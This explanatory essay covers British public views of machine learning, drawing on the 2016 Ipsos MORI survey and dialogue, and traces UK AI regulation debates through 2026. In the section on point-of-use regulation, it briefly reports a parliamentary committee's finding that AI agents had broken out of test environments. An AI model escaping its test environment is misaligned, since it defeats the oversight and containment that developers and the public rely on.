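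The description of informed users needs more revision. In 2017 the Royal Society expected them to choose between algorithms, whereas many people now give instructions to one general-purpose system and judge its output. Knowing some programming probably still helps, because it is hard to check code that one can't read. But a conversion course that spends months teaching routine coding may prepare students for work that employers no longer need people to do.

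## What did it say about public trust, and what followed for regulation?

The Royal Society told the Lords committee that people were pragmatic about machine learning and judged it mostly by who was using it and what for. It based this on research Ipsos MORI had done for it in 2016. The finding matters for regulation because if people welcome one use of a technology and fear another, a single set of rules may suit neither.

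### What people knew

Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) reports on a survey, a public dialogue and an online community. For the survey, Ipsos MORI interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over at home between 22 January and 8 February 2016, and weighted the answers to match the national population.

Only 9% of respondents had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% said they knew at least a fair amount about it. But 89% had heard of at least one of eight examples of its use. The most familiar was computers that recognise speech and answer questions (76%), and the least familiar was computers that invest in the stock market (30%).

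Opinion on machine learning in general was evenly split, with 29% thinking the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% thinking the risks outweighed the benefits, and 36% thinking they were equal. Opinions on particular uses were much more one-sided.

| Use of machine learning | Benefits greater | Equal | Risks greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces on CCTV to catch criminals | 61% | 18% | 15% |
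| Recognising speech and answering questions | 54% | 27% | 13% |
| Analysing medical records to help diagnose patients | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Robots that help in the home, for example with care | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Advertising based on web browsing | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Military robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| Investing in the stock market | 18% | 31% | 41% |

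The wording probably affected some of these answers. The question about facial recognition, for example, mentioned catching criminals but not the risk of identifying the wrong person.

### The tests people applied

The dialogue gave people more time to think. In March 2016, Ipsos MORI held workshops in London and Birmingham, each lasting a Friday evening and all of Saturday. It also ran evening groups in Oxford, for people comfortable with technology, and in Huddersfield, for people who relied heavily on public services. Recruiters found participants on the street and used quotas to get a mix of ages and backgrounds. The groups discussed examples from health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art.

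In the passage of AIC0168 that the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence quoted, the Society listed what participants had considered:

- what the people using the technology seemed to intend
- who would benefit
- whether the task needed machine learning at all
- whether any of the activities felt clearly inappropriate
- whether a human took part in the decision
- how accurate the system was, and what its errors would cost.

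Participants' favourite example was about breast cancer. Traditionally, someone looked at tissue through a microscope and assessed three features to predict how the patient would fare. Researchers at Stanford University built a model that measured 6,642 features of the cancer and the tissue around it. It analysed the images better than people did and found useful features that nobody had known about.

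Using machine learning to diagnose cancer easily met most of the participants' criteria. It was intended to help patients, and they thought the public would benefit. It also seemed necessary to them because no doctor could weigh thousands of features. However, they thought it inappropriate for a machine to tell someone that they had cancer, and insisted that a doctor check the result, decide on treatment and break the news. The Stanford result reassured them about accuracy, and they expected experienced consultants to catch mistakes.

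Participants saw no need for machine-written poetry, since people already write poems. With driverless cars, they were more concerned about accuracy. The Birmingham group compared a world in which human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year with one in which malfunctioning driverless cars cause 500. Many participants still wanted an assurance that driverless cars would cause no accidents. Taken literally, that means accepting 500 extra deaths a year. But the comparison left out the years when both kinds of car would share the road. One participant expected that period to be especially dangerous, and his argument made the whole group more cautious.

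The tests don't determine how much weight each consideration should have. Some participants thought it undignified for a robot to help an elderly person wash. Another, who was struggling to cope and getting no help, said they would like one. All were considering who would benefit and what was appropriate, but they reached opposite conclusions.

### What the research can and cannot show

Ipsos MORI warned that the dialogue could explain why people held a view but not how many held it. The survey represents the population, but most of its answers were first reactions from people who had never heard of machine learning.

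The organisers also gave participants the facts. Participants trusted the cancer software partly because they learned that it had already worked in one university's study, but that doesn't show how well it would work in a busy NHS hospital. The research did not cover employment or automated government decisions in detail, although people often have little choice about either.

The dialogue is also harder to use in arguments about regulation because of how it was designed. Participants judged machine learning case by case partly because Ipsos MORI gave them separate cases. Ipsos MORI acknowledged that this made general questions about ethics and regulation harder for them. The discussion might have gone differently if the workshops had opened with one system that could diagnose illness, teach children and write poems, though that would have been a strange choice in 2016, when systems mostly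 did one job each.

### Trust in AI, or judgement about it?

Witnesses who spoke to the Lords committee disagreed about the purpose of public engagement. Many AI researchers thought that films and sensational journalism had made people too negative about AI. They feared AI would face the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops met in the 1990s and 2000s. Some witnesses wanted to prevent this by using public engagement to build trust.

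Others replied that some AI would not deserve trust. If a company designs a system to mislead its customers, greater trust makes the deception easier. David Edgerton, a historian of science at King's College London, warned Parliament and government against trying to "ensure that people embrace changes that are dictated from above". He wanted them to give people choices instead.

David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, thought, as did other witnesses, that people needed the skills to decide for themselves what to trust. He complained about "utter puff" in the media but said researchers were responsible for making the subject clear. The Royal Statistical Society also called for public deliberation, in which people hear the arguments and weigh them before giving a view.

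Edgerton and Spiegelhalter had the better argument, because a campaign can build trust without improving the technology, while people who can judge a system for themselves give its makers a reason to improve it. The Royal Society had some sympathy with both sides. It worried about a backlash, but it had also paid for research in which people were free to say no, and it called for more public dialogue in its machine learning report.

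The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said government should build public confidence in how to use AI and explain its risks, rather than promote "an entirely positive view" of it. The committee also wanted people to know when AI was making significant decisions about them. It left this to a voluntary scheme run by industry, even though it described AdChoices, an earlier voluntary scheme, as "largely ineffective".

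### From separate cases to separate regulators

According to the World Economic Forum's (2017) summary of the machine learning report, the Society wanted each industry's existing regulators to oversee machine learning, rather than having rules for the technology itself. Data was the exception, which led to the later proposal for a data stewardship body.

The public research gives this position some support, because most of the tests depend on facts about a particular field. A health regulator knows how much harm a missed tumour can do and when a consultant is likely to notice one, and it doesn't need to know how cars brake.

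The Lords committee reached much the same view. It thought AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators were best placed to act, provided they had enough money and power. But its five ethical principles applied to every sector, and it thought they could support regulation if it was needed later.

The dialogue's findings fit this mixture better than a purely sectoral approach. Participants reached different conclusions about cancer software and driverless cars, but they applied the same criteria to both. They also wanted people to stay involved in medicine, teaching and social care. The Oxford group said a bank should explain why its algorithm had refused someone a mortgage, and that demand makes just as much sense for a rejected job application.

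Some of their worries were about data passing between sectors, for example that a supermarket might sell its customers' shopping records to an insurer, which could then raise their premiums. Participants mostly preferred oversight independent of government but didn't agree on its form. One person in Huddersfield asked whether there was "a body that's just looking at this sort of thing".

### What if one system works in every sector?

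General-purpose models have made it harder to defend regulating AI sector by sector. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, can serve many purposes rather than one specific task.

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all buy software built on the same model, which sometimes produces made-up details when a document is missing. The health regulator may notice false entries in patients' notes, and the financial regulator may notice false reasons for refusing loans. Each can deal with the organisations in its own field but may lack the power to examine the model or make its developer fix it. The school may never hear about the problem.

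On 4 June 2026 the Lords debated whether Britain needed a cross-sector AI bill. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who opened the debate, said AI was rejecting young job applicants who didn't know it was involved and would have little redress if they did (Hansard (2026)). He later asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd said AI raised the same problems in legal services as elsewhere, such as bias and confidentiality. He wanted one set of principles, with adjustments for each sector.

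Lord Clement-Jones also called for a cross-sector framework. He had chaired the committee that advised against AI-specific regulation in 2018, and Holmes had been a member. The committee had said only that such regulation was inappropriate "at this stage", so the two men weren't necessarily contradicting themselves.

Several speakers defended the existing approach. Lord Markham thought that no single regulator could cover everything from health to defence. Baroness Antrobus said that warfare needed its own rules. Lord Young of Acton argued that more regulation would favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over new competitors.

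Lord Harper opposed a single regulator too, but he supported a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. The participants had done something similar in 2016, when they applied the same tests to each case. Baroness Harding of Winscombe wanted a longer public debate first, led by a commission like the Warnock inquiry, which the academies had also admired.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that most AI systems should face regulation "at the point of use", by regulators who understood their sectors. She said consistency was not always the most important principle. She didn't say what would happen in a field without a regulator.

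Her approach suits a finished product, such as the cancer software, but works less well for dangers that arise before anyone buys or uses a system. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments. A model that escapes during testing has not yet reached its point of use, so a sector regulator would have nothing to inspect until it was too late.

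### Do people want stricter rules than they did in 2016?

In the June debate, Clement-Jones cited figures from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. He said 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries.

The nearest figure from 2016 looks lower. Ipsos MORI reported that 71% wanted government to play some role in developing machine learning, a total that combines the 37% who wanted private development with rules and the 34% who wanted public funding for research. Respondents could choose only one option, so anyone who wanted both rules and funding had to pick one. The total excludes the 8% who wanted government to act against machine learning, for example by passing laws to discourage research.

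The questions are too different to show how far opinion has moved. One asked about an independent regulator for AI, and the other about government's part in developing a technology that few people could name. It is also easier to support a regulator when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. The question behind the 48% figure did mention a reason for lighter rules, and opinion on it was much more divided. Few people in either survey wanted no rules at all. In 2016, only 12% chose private development without them.

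### The law at the end of 2026

Britain still has no general AI law. Companies must follow existing rules on matters such as data protection, product safety, employment and online safety, as Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but later dropped the plan. In January 2026 it instead asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

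In May the government announced a bill to let companies test new products in "sandboxes", where regulators relax some rules under supervision. Clement-Jones feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to remove legal protections permanently.

The government does have a body that examines models across sectors, the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. It had tested more than 30 models by June 2026, and the minister said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. But it is a unit within a government department, not a regulator, and it relies on companies' voluntary co-operation. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make it an independent body in law, so that a later government couldn't close it overnight.

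On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Among other things, the country had no legal power to demand access to a model or halt a release, and developers had no duty to report incidents. The committee did not think one law would be enough, and suggested combining targeted regulation with a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

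The government's position was unsettled that autumn. In September a spokesperson told Business Quarter that "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Its effect will depend largely on the more detailed regulations that ministers plan to write after consulting industry.

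By December the government wanted an international agreement before any dedicated British AI law, and hoped to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure that agreement (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that if Britain acted alone it could lose access to technology developed overseas (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)).

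This is a reasonable concern, since most leading developers are in the United States and China and could release their models elsewhere first. Lord Black of Brentwood had argued in June that large technology companies would not leave over proportionate rules. He cited Google, which had just given publishers more control over how it used their work after Britain's competition regulator imposed conditions on its search business. But a company may accept conditions on search more readily than a law that could delay its newest model.

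Reynolds's warning also applies mainly to rules for developers. It is a much weaker objection to Harper's proposal, which would place duties on British regulators, and it doesn't justify leaving the job applicants Holmes discussed without redress when a British employer uses software to reject them.
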